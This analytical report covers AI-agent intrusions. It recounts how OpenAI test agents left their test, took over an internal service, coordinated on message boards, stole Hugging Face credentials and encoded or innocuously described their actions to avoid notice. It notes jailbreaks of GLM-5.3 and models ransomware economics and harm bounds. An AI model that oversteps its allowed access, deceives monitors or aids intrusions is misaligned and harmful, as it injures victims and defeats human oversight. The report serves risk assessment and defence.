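More errors followed from the first. One agent took on the role of coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might host the software the tests were about, so it had other agents search for a connection, but they found none. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. One tried to force its machine to restart and never returned, and the others warned each other not to try the same thing. Agents also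 made at least two confident predictions of when the next wave of restarts would come, and both were wrong.

The agents coordinated unevenly. They developed rules for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing a risky step, and many followed them. But one agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name and triggered an action that nobody had intended. A third found that its work had changed while it was waiting, and could not tell whether the cause was carelessness or malice.

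By July 13, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer, which had been their main aim for most of the week. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR warns that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### Why the errors did not stop the intrusion

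The message board made up for much of this unreliability. What an agent has learned is normally lost when it loses its place or runs out of time. Here, agents posted working methods, stolen credentials and notes for their successors. The agent that started the main board had nearly used up its budget when another agent with the same task arrived, so it handed over a file of its findings.

Agents that share their successes can be far more reliable as a group than any one of them is alone. Suppose an intrusion has ten hard steps and an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each. One agent working alone has essentially no chance of finishing. If 700 agents try each step independently and share every success, the chance that at least one gets through a given step is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%, and the chance of completing all ten steps is 99%.

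The real agents were far from independent, because nearly all ran on the same model and many duplicated each other's work. But what happened fits this pattern. One agent found the first way in, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds switched to the new target within hours. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The laboratory tests suggested that splitting a budget among many separate attempts helps little in a long operation, but these attempts were no longer separate once agents could build on each other's progress.

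Few criminals could afford to copy this, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days just to analyse what a small fraction of them had done. Using the same method with fewer agents would cost less, but each hard step would be less likely to succeed. With 50 agents instead of 700, the chance of getting through all ten steps in the example falls from 99% to less than 0.01%.

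### How the companies noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. The table lists the main alerts after that.

| Date | What people or monitoring systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents scanning machines inside OpenAI's research network (a "port sweep") | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
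| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic crashed the internal software service | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and resumed testing on July 7 |
| About July 13 | Related security signals at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| July 19–20 | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to Hugging Face |

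The monitoring software detected the port sweep, and the responders correctly identified the test behind it. They also saw that agents were using the software service to send messages, but wrongly decided that this was no reason to stop. The activity may have seemed harmless because they knew it came from an approved test. A company might dismiss strange behaviour by one of its own AI agents in the same way.

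The crash on July 4 interrupted work, so responders looked more closely and found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents controlled the service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted with a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. But the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. The day after testing resumed, agents found another way to leave messages.

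Hugging Face said on July 16 that software using language models to sort security records had linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. In the company's later technical timeline, as noze summarises it, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nothing had raised their priority or connected them in time. Both accounts can be correct if the software made the connection only after the agents had been inside for a day or two.

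The agents first read private files early on Saturday, and Hugging Face cut them off more than 57 hours later, on Monday at about 14:14 UTC. The dates suggest that the weekend contributed to the delay, as does one of the improvements Hugging Face announced, which was to alert a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

By then, the attack had already largely faded. At about 01:30 on Sunday, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face's response removed the remaining agents and prevented further theft, but an apparently unrelated event inside OpenAI may have done more to limit the attack.

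OpenAI took another week to learn that it was responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so because they were involved in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered the two incidents were the same.

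### Did the volume expose the agents?

The crash on July 4 was the only case where the agents' noise clearly led someone to investigate. The agents sent so much traffic that they broke a service people needed, and somebody had to find out why. The alert on July 19 concerned an unusual kind of activity. The port sweep was noisy, but it led to no action.

During the Hugging Face attack, the number of actions the agents took evidently had little effect on whether they were stopped. They carried out about 11,600 of the recovered actions over Saturday and Sunday, and nobody shut them out. If each action had independently had even a 0.1% chance of triggering an effective response, the agents would have had about a one in 100,000 chance of getting through the weekend.

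The main lesson for the detection model is that the actions were not independent. If a monitoring tool gives one request low priority, it will probably do the same with the next thousand like it. Repeated actions therefore lengthen the record more than they raise the risk of a response. An action that is new in kind or breaks something raises that risk more than another repetition does.

The agents also hid some of their activity, whether or not they meant to deceive defenders. They sent commands through ordinary public websites, which a company would have little reason to block, and encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the records found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. At least one agent wrote an innocent-sounding description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, though the change never took effect.

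Hugging Face later used AI to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events and worked out which credentials to replace. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would normally take days. Leading commercial models refused the work because the attack data looked like an attempt at hacking, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. Traces in the records also helped the two companies confirm that they were investigating the same incident.

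A detailed record can help investigators warn other targets during a long campaign, though it does little to help the first victim.

Volume is also only one way for an agent to give itself away. The DeepSeek agent revealed its operator through a single mistake.

### The cases compared

| Case | Targets | Time | People's part | Known harm | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
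| GTG-1002, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | Total not published | Chose targets, approved key steps | A handful of breaches, data stolen | Anthropic noticed the misuse of its model |
| Mexican government, disclosed February 2026 | Nine government bodies | About seven weeks | One operator directed two AI tools | Breaches at several agencies | Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials |
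| DeepSeek campaign, May 2026 | More than 460, including manual attacks | Total not published | Made all the confirmed breaches by hand | Data stolen from three organisations, commands run on 11 systems | The agent exposed its operator's files |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | One main target | About two and a half days | Started the test but did not direct the attack | Test solutions, code and credentials stolen | Hugging Face connected security signals |
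| Ransom intrusion, disclosed September 2026 | One company | Under 10 hours | Set goals and made the main decisions | Powerful credentials stolen, ransom demanded | Unit 42 responded to the incident |
| Credential theft, disclosed September 2026 | One cloud system as a base, then third parties | Under six hours | Broke in first and wrote the instructions | Thousands of credentials stolen | Google's Mandiant investigated |

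The worst confirmed outcomes in the published accounts are thefts of data and credentials, which may reflect what agents can do, what these attackers wanted or which cases have become public. None of the accounts gives a total cost in dollars or describes a long shutdown like the one at Jaguar Land Rover.

Companies rarely publish reports of failed attacks. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious intrusion attempts, of which 50 succeed, and the public learns of one success in ten but only one failure in 500. The published record would contain five successes and about two failures, a success rate of roughly 70% when the true rate is 5%. The DeepSeek session is valuable partly because it records an agent's failure in detail, and it became public only because the agent made another mistake.

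The public cases also exclude successful attacks that nobody noticed, as records of human intrusions do, so agents are probably less noisy than they appear. The table would not include an agent that stole a few files and left unnoticed, or one whose victim assumed the intruder was a person.

We can infer very little from the six cases in the table, which came from a period of about a year, about how many intrusions agents have carried out or how often they succeed, because of how the cases came to light. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the attackers used its service, but no developer watches an open-weight model that runs on an attacker's own machines. Gambit Security and Unit 42 had the attackers' own files. The Hugging Face intrusion is the only case in which published evidence shows that the victim's own monitoring raised the alarm, and it involved hundreds of agents with no particular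 reason to avoid detection.

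## Expert estimates of harm from AI-assisted attacks

Researchers have used expert judgement to fill these gaps in the public record. In 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk group SaferAI, built separate models of nine kinds of attack. In 2026, a second group calculated how much one advanced AI model could add to worldwide cybercrime losses.

### From judgements to dollars

Each of the nine SaferAI models combines a tier of attacker, a type of victim and a method. They range from an amateur's email fraud to a leading state's theft of defence secrets. Within two pairs, the models differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets.

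The team first used past incidents to estimate a baseline for each model, which was the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI. One outside expert reviewed each baseline. To link losses to AI ability, the team chose two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The experts then judged, for example, how many criminal groups would attempt an attack if AI could solve a particular task, and how likely each step of the attack was to succeed.

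The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One model required 50 such sets of answers from each expert in each round, so the human experts covered only the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

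Finally, the team combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picked one expert, drew a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The team then examined the spread of results across many runs.

### Ransomware against small businesses

In this model, criminal groups of about ten people exploit a flaw in a company's internet-facing software, copy its data and encrypt its files. The victims have 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline, ten groups each make 200 attempts per year. The figure of 200 is a judgement, because three ways of estimating it gave 150, 350 and 400.

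An attempt succeeds only if every step works:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

These are, in order, the chances of getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, exploring the network, moving to other machines, collecting data, staying in contact with the compromised machines, copying the data out and encrypting the files. About 128 of the 2,000 attempts therefore succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The baseline loss is about $102 million a year.

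The next table shows the simulated experts' estimates of how AI would change the main inputs. Each entry is the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets where Murray and colleagues report one.

| Input | No useful AI | AI of 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
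| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Chance of lateral movement | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5 million) |

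The uplift from each source is calculated by multiplying the most likely values, as in the baseline calculation. With the AI of 2025, volume rises by 29% and the chance of success by 71%, and the yearly loss reaches about $260 million, or 2.5 times the baseline. With AI that solves both benchmarks, volume and the chance of success each roughly double, and the yearly loss reaches about $590 million, or 5.7 times the baseline.

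These multiples are rough because they ignore the ranges. In the full simulation, the most likely loss with the AI of 2025 is $103 million, with a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely loss is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The simulation gives lower central figures partly because many of the step probabilities could fall further than they could rise.

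### Results across the nine models

The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was in email fraud by amateurs, because AI can write personalised messages and gather information about victims. Attack volume rose most in that model and in the model of data theft by lone professionals. The chance of success rose in every model except those of data theft by lone professionals and espionage by a leading state.

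Extra attempts by existing attackers were not the biggest influence on the total in any model. The simulated experts said groups would not attack much more often because they risked attracting the police and lacked infrastructure. The experts also saw little sign that ransomware gangs would move on to large companies, but the estimates of successful attacks on small companies rose considerably.

The simulated experts estimated that the AI of 2025 would reduce the number of espionage attacks by a leading state, their chance of success and the damage per attack. They argued that it would slow such attackers down and could mislead them. This fits the GTG-1002 campaign, in which the AI invented findings, although a skilled spy could stop using a tool that didn't help.

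Part of the fall is an artefact of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the team calculated the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline for some quantity runs from 5 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 24. If an expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the average falls to 10. The model then shows AI cutting the quantity by more than half, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

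### Disagreement about quantities

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per victim, than about the probability that a step works. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the errors multiply, the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total loss more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The eight models without a human panel may therefore understate the risk.

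Murray and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far experts' estimates of it can differ. This also limits how much greater reliability can increase the harm. An agent that never failed would raise the chance of success in the ransomware model from 6.4% to 100%, about a 16-fold increase. The model does not cap the number of attempts, so the experts were least certain about that number, which is also what a fast but unreliable attacker changes most.

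The estimates of attempts look low given how little it costs to run an agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range was $168. At that price, a group with $1 million could pay for about 5,950 attempts, which is 30 times the baseline and more than eight times the top of the simulated experts' range. The earlier caveats about other costs and safeguards still apply, but the comparison suggests that computing costs would not limit attempts to 250 a year.

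Some of the human experts doubted that groups would want to attack so much more often, since this could draw attention. Others said the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. The gang LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the gang's name. These are good reasons to expect attacks to grow less than the price of computing would allow, but they apply less to someone who wants to cause disruption and doesn't need to be paid.

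### A worldwide estimate

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add to worldwide losses in a year if anyone could use it through the developer's online service. They wanted a common scale for comparing AI companies' safety rules. Starting from a baseline of $500 billion in losses and defence spending, they divided it among ten types of attack and calculated, for each one:

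added harm = extra attempts as a share of baseline × baseline attempts × success rate of the extra attempts × loss per success

For phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), the baseline is 80 million attempts. AI adds 20%, or 16 million more. Of these added attempts, 12% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion.

| Attack | Extra attempts | Success rate, baseline | Success rate, extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm |
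|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 20% | 10% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 15% | 10% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email payment fraud | 15% | 17% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small companies | 10% | 20% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.3 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 10% | 50% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 10% | 50% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |

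Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would help little with the other four types, which include attacks on suppliers and critical infrastructure, so these account for only $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion total.

The researchers assumed every number in the table except the 60% success rate, which comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The calculation would give $49.9 billion if the model had failed every attempt and $79.9 billion if it had succeeded every time, so most of the estimate depends on how much extra phishing, fraud and simple malware AI will produce.

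The total is also proportional to the baseline, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The next table shows the added harm for different kinds of access.

| Who can use the model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
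| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The differences between the rows are also assumptions. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about unrestricted access through an online service, where they estimate that the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year at every baseline.

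Anterola and colleagues also warn that their way of estimating the number of attempted attacks could fail. They tie extra attempts to the baseline, which makes sense if people still run the attacks, but one person with autonomous agents might launch orders of magnitude more attempts than a person could without them. The researchers therefore call their estimate conservative about volume.

Ten times as many extra attempts would add $679 billion in harm, more than the entire baseline, if success rates and losses per successful attack stayed the same. Both would probably fall as vulnerable targets ran out and warnings spread, so scaling the estimate by volume alone would probably overstate the harm.

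Another gap is that the calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the attempts that criminals already make also succeeded at those rates, the first six types of attack would add another $96.5 billion.

The two studies also start from very different baselines. Murray and colleagues' baseline of $102 million a year covers about 100 of the roughly 3,000 people who they think carry out ransomware attacks for the larger gangs. Scaling it up to all 3,000 gives about $3 billion a year, whereas Anterola and colleagues put ransomware against small companies at $55 billion. The scopes are not identical, but the 18-fold gap is much larger than the effect of AI in either study.

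### Outdated benchmarks

The column for the AI of 2025 in the ransomware table is out of date. It is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and OpenAI's o3, which solved 12.5% of those on BountyBench. By July 2026 the best Cybench score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy. The last column is probably closer to current AI, but its estimates may be too low, because a benchmark cannot distinguish between models that solve everything in it.

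Even in 2025, the scores were hard to translate into a level of ability. The team ranked the BountyBench tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47. The five that o3 solved ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, so the model missed many easy tasks and solved some very hard ones. The team treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest. A single level of ability cannot represent an agent this uneven, which may get through a difficult step and then fail at a simple one.

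A critic commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about this work on the forum LessWrong, suggested that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. The authors replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and that some experts had seen little connection between a task and the step they had to estimate. They plan to add cyber ranges, records of agents' actions and real incidents. Asking directly would avoid the mismatch, but it would hide that the experts disagree mainly about quantities.

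### Partial intrusions and noise

Murray and colleagues count an attack as harmful only if every step works. In the baseline, about 1,200 of the 2,000 attempts get into a company and 128 finish, so the estimate includes no losses from the other 1,072 intrusions. If each cost $38,000, the median claim among small businesses in Verizon's insurance data, they would add about $41 million, or 40% of the total. This omission matters especially for agents that often get in but fail at a later step. The team acknowledges the simplification and says it keeps the number of estimates manageable. The experts judged each step on the condition that the previous one had worked, so the team does not assume that the steps are independent.

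Neither study has a separate term for the risk that failed attempts alert defenders. Murray and colleagues include detection in each step's chance of success, and some of their experts noted that trial and error during lateral movement could raise alarms. But in their model, a failed attempt at one company never makes the next company harder to attack.

Warnings between companies could greatly reduce the number of breaches. If companies warned each other and each attempt had a 1% chance of exposure, as in the earlier example, a group relying on one software flaw would breach at most about six companies on average, however many it attacked. Without warnings, 2,000 attempts would breach about 128.

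The 60% success rate in the worldwide estimate comes from a cyber range without any defenders, so it is a poor guide to attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues also calculated a rate of 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each step of this kind of attack, mostly using Murray and colleagues' ransomware figures, but they did not use it in the total. Replacing 60% with 8.4% would cut the added harm to large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

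Both groups also leave out any improvement in defence due to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues tested how much the omission affects their estimate. If better defences prevented half the added harm from the simpler attacks (the first four in their table), the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

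### Small panels

Nine experts are too few to average out an extreme opinion. If eight expect AI to double losses and one expects a 100-fold increase, the average is a 13-fold increase, which none of them predicted. This may have happened in the ransomware study, where the human panel's average lay above the middle half of the simulated results. The team also invited experts it could readily find, not a representative sample. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

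The five simulated experts were all the same AI model with different instructions, so they are not a substitute for a larger panel. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which may reflect a lack of diversity more than a better understanding of the problem. The worldwide estimate did not use a panel, and Anterola and colleagues say structured expert judgement and incident data should replace their figures.

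### Testing the estimates against events

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are easier to correct than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and none appears, something in the model must be wrong. Predictions of small increases are much harder to test. The worldwide estimate is a 13.6% rise over the baseline, which could easily go unnoticed, since losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025 alone, for many reasons.

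Official judgements can be even harder to score. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that advanced AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs "may favour attackers". To test that view, someone would have to specify which costs to count and over what period.

Insurers typically set prices a year at a time, so a year is a natural period for their estimates. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the central question as how far a year's results could differ from what the insurer expected. The ransomware model's range of $9 million to $1.7 billion is more useful for answering that question than its most likely value.

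Ransom payments offer a better test than total losses because researchers can count them. Multiplying the most likely values in the ransomware model gives ransom income of 2.8 times the baseline if every group used the AI of 2025. Chainalysis found that payments in 2025 were flat or slightly down. This is only weak evidence against the model because the model assumes that all attackers have full access to AI and that defenders do not respond. Payments for 2026 will be a stronger test because attackers have had longer to adopt AI and have much better AI models to use.

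## A bound on harm over the next year

The expert estimates don't settle how much harm fast but unreliable agents could do soon. SaferAI's simulated experts expected attackers to make few extra attempts, and Anterola and colleagues had no term for failed attempts that alert defenders. The calculation below accounts for both extra attempts and alerted defenders over the twelve months from December 2026. It is illustrative and does not come from a published study. Several inputs are guesses, so it is better at showing which inputs matter than at predicting total harm.

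The bound covers break-ins to organisations' networks in which agents do most of the work and the attacker wants money. It excludes fraud that needs no break-in. It also excludes worms and long espionage operations, which need separate treatment because an average would hide them.

### The floor

Public accounts from September 2025 to September 2026 describe AI agents helping to break into roughly 15 organisations. These include a handful in the GTG-1002 campaign, several Mexican government bodies, Hugging Face and the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. None of the accounts gives a full cost. The median loss in Cyentia's public records is $603,000, so 15 break-ins at that cost would total about $9 million.

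This lower bound is safe but not very informative, because harm next year could fall below it only if attackers used agents less than they do now, even though the agents had improved.

### The central case

SaferAI's researchers thought that about 3,000 people carry out ransomware attacks for the larger gangs. The central case assumes that a fifth of them, 600 people, let agents do most of the work. Rapid7 found in October that people still drove most attacks, so the share is probably below half.

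In SaferAI's baseline, a gang of ten makes 200 attempts a year, or 20 per person. With a 2,000-hour working year, each attempt takes 100 hours of work. Anthropic estimated that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort in GTG-1002. If the same were true of a ransomware gang, an attempt would take a person 10 to 20 hours, and each person could make 100 to 200 attempts a year. The central case uses 100 attempts per person, for a total of 60,000. At GTG-1002's success rate of about 17%, agents would get into 10,200 networks.

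New tests give some idea of what would happen next. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with Mythos, a closed Anthropic model from June. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports the scores. One test range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections. Starting inside the network, Kimi completed all 23 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 2 of 10. When they started outside with no passwords, Kimi finished in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos never did.

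The earlier retry formula let an agent keep trying forever, so every agent eventually finished. Real agents get stuck. Suppose instead that an agent gets two useful tries at each step. With a step reliability of 0.77, it gets through a step 94.7% of the time and through all 23 steps 29% of the time, which is close to Kimi's result. (With only ten runs, anything from about 0.67 to 0.86 would fit.)

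Doing Life had no defenders, so the calculation has to add them. Let p be step reliability, d the chance that a failed try raises an alert somebody acts on, T the hours the agent needs and R the mean containment time. If any alert comes at the start, then

chance of finishing = A + (B − A) × e^(−T/R)

where B = (p + (1 − p)p)^23 is the chance of getting through every step, and A = (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p)^23 is the chance of doing so without an alert. The central case takes d as 10%. It takes T as 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, and R as 28 hours, the time the Dutch institute needed after detecting its intruders. A is then 19%, B is 29%, and the agent finishes 24% of the time.

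Attackers would therefore reach their goal in about 2,490 of the 10,200 intrusions. At $815,000 each, SaferAI's figure for ransomware against a small business, these would cost $2.0 billion. The other 7,700 would cost about $0.3 billion at $38,000 each, the median small-business claim in Verizon's insurance data, bringing the total to $2.3 billion.

Agents would cause only part of this harm. By SaferAI's baseline, the same 600 people would complete about 770 attacks without them. The total also leaves out rare, enormous losses. One attack as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover would more than double it.

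### What limits the volume

Computing costs hardly limit attackers. Faisal puts the cost of each successful Kimi run at about $42. At that price, 600,000 attempts would cost about $25 million, or about 3% of the $820 million that gangs collected in ransoms in 2025. New exploits are also cheap to develop. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

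Account bans are an obstacle for attackers who depend on a closed model. Anthropic caught 793 attackers misusing its models in a year, more than the number of people in the central case. But bans don't reach people who run an open-weight model themselves, and the models' refusals don't stop them either. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that SaferAI set. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

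Server and hosting companies still have a weaker form of control. Kimi K3, from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has nearly three trillion parameters, and a model of that size needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter. Most criminals would have to rent servers or pay a hosting service to run one, and either company could cut them off. The ceiling on harm assumes that no company does this.

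The supply of vulnerable organisations is a firmer limit, though hard to measure. The DeepSeek agent described earlier sampled about 100 of 25,209 systems in China that ran one program, and three had vulnerable versions. That suggests about 760 such systems for one flaw. The US agency CISA has been adding about 190 flaws a year to its list of those that attackers use. If each flaw exposed 760 organisations, attackers could reach about 140,000 in a year. With sampling error alone, the figure could be anywhere from 29,000 to 405,000. It could also be too low because it covers only one country, or too high because a vulnerable version is not always open to attack, and none of the systems that the agent checked was.

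Finally, gangs have to negotiate with victims and launder the proceeds. Ransoms and stolen cryptocurrency came to about $4.2 billion in 2025, judging by Chainalysis's ransom total and North Korea's reported share of thefts. Suppose gangs could launder another $4.2 billion from agent-run extortion. Fewer than a third of victims pay, so the average ransom across all victims, including those who pay nothing, is about $165,000. At that average, the limit would be about 25,500 victims.

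### The inputs and the three totals

The ceiling uses the top of the range for the number of people, attempts per person, chance of getting in, step reliability and loss per finished intrusion. It leaves the other inputs at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using agents for most of the work | 600 | 150–3,000 | SaferAI's 3,000 ransomware operators; the share is an assumption |
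| Attempts per person per year | 100 | 20–200 | SaferAI's baseline and Anthropic's estimate of human effort |
| Chance of getting in | 17% | 6–35% | GTG-1002, taking a handful as five of 30 |
| Step reliability | 0.77 | 0.6–0.9 | Kimi's result in Faisal; two tries per step is an assumption |
| Chance that a failure raises an effective alert | 10% | 1–50% | Assumption |
| Time needed after getting in | 15.4 hours | 5.3–42.6 hours | The two Astra models on Zero Energy |
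| Mean containment time | 28 hours | 70 minutes–100 hours | Dutch institute; CrowdStrike's old target; the top is an assumption |
| Loss per finished intrusion | $815,000 | $465,000–$1.7 million | SaferAI's recovery costs plus the average ransom |
| Loss per unfinished intrusion | $38,000 | $0–$83,000 | Verizon's insurance claims |
| Computing cost per attempt | $42 | $1–$429 | Faisal and earlier range tests |
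| Vulnerable organisations within reach | 140,000 | 29,000–405,000 | Unit 42's account of the DeepSeek agent; CISA's catalogue |
| Ransoms that gangs can launder | $4.2 billion | $0.8–4.2 billion | Chainalysis; reported cryptocurrency thefts |

| Stage | Central case | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Break-ins | 10,200 | 210,000, reduced to 140,000 by the supply of vulnerable organisations |
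| Intrusions that finish | 2,490 | 102,000, reduced to 25,500 by laundering |
| Total harm | $2.3 billion | $47 billion |

The ceiling is 20 times the central case, and the floor is about 1/250 of it. In the central case, gangs would collect about $410 million in ransoms, half the total for 2025, so laundering would not yet limit them.

This constraint would not apply to someone who only wanted to cause damage. If attackers wrecked all 102,000 networks without asking for money, the upper bound on harm would be about $155 billion. But nearly all of the 3,000 people in the calculation attack companies for a living, and reaching that figure would require them to work unpaid.

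### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their central values.

| Input changed | Total at the value best for defenders | Total at the value best for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Step reliability, 0.6 or 0.9 | $0.5 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Attempts per person, 20 or 200 | $0.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Loss per finished intrusion, $465,000 or $1.7 million | $1.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
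| Alerts per failure, 50% or 1% | $1.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Containment time, 70 minutes or 100 hours | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

Step reliability affects the total most, because a small change compounds over 23 steps. Lowering it from 0.77 to 0.7 cuts the share of intrusions that finish from 24% to 9%. The number of targets has the next largest effect, and halving it halves the harm.

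Better detection or faster containment alone reduces harm only a little. If half of all failures raised an alert but containment still took 28 hours, most alerted defenders would be too late. If containment took 70 minutes but only a tenth of failures raised an alert, many intruders would finish before anyone responded. With both improvements, only 3% of intrusions would finish and the total would drop to $0.6 billion. A company that buys monitoring software without paying anyone to respond at night gets little of this benefit.

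### When more attempts reduce harm

More attempts add harm when the attacks are independent and target separate companies, until no vulnerable organisations are left. But if one alert ruins the whole operation, more attempts can reduce the harm.

The gang in the earlier example wants to encrypt all its victims' files on the same night. In the central case, an agent that gets into a network has a 32% chance of raising an alert, so each attempt has about a 5% chance of exposing the plan. Expected harm is highest when the gang attacks about 18 targets, which yields only 0.2 victims on average. A careful team that exposed itself in one attempt per 1,000 could keep raising its expected harm by adding targets, up to about 1,000.

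Checking the agents' reports can also take time from more profitable work. At a guess, a criminal with 2,000 hours a year might need five hours to check each attempt and 200 hours to negotiate with each victim and collect the money. At the central success rate, the criminal earns the most by making about 150 attempts, which leaves time for six victims. Checking 300 attempts takes 1,500 hours and leaves time for only two or three victims, so the criminal's income falls by more than half. Any company whose files the agent has already encrypted still suffers the damage, however.

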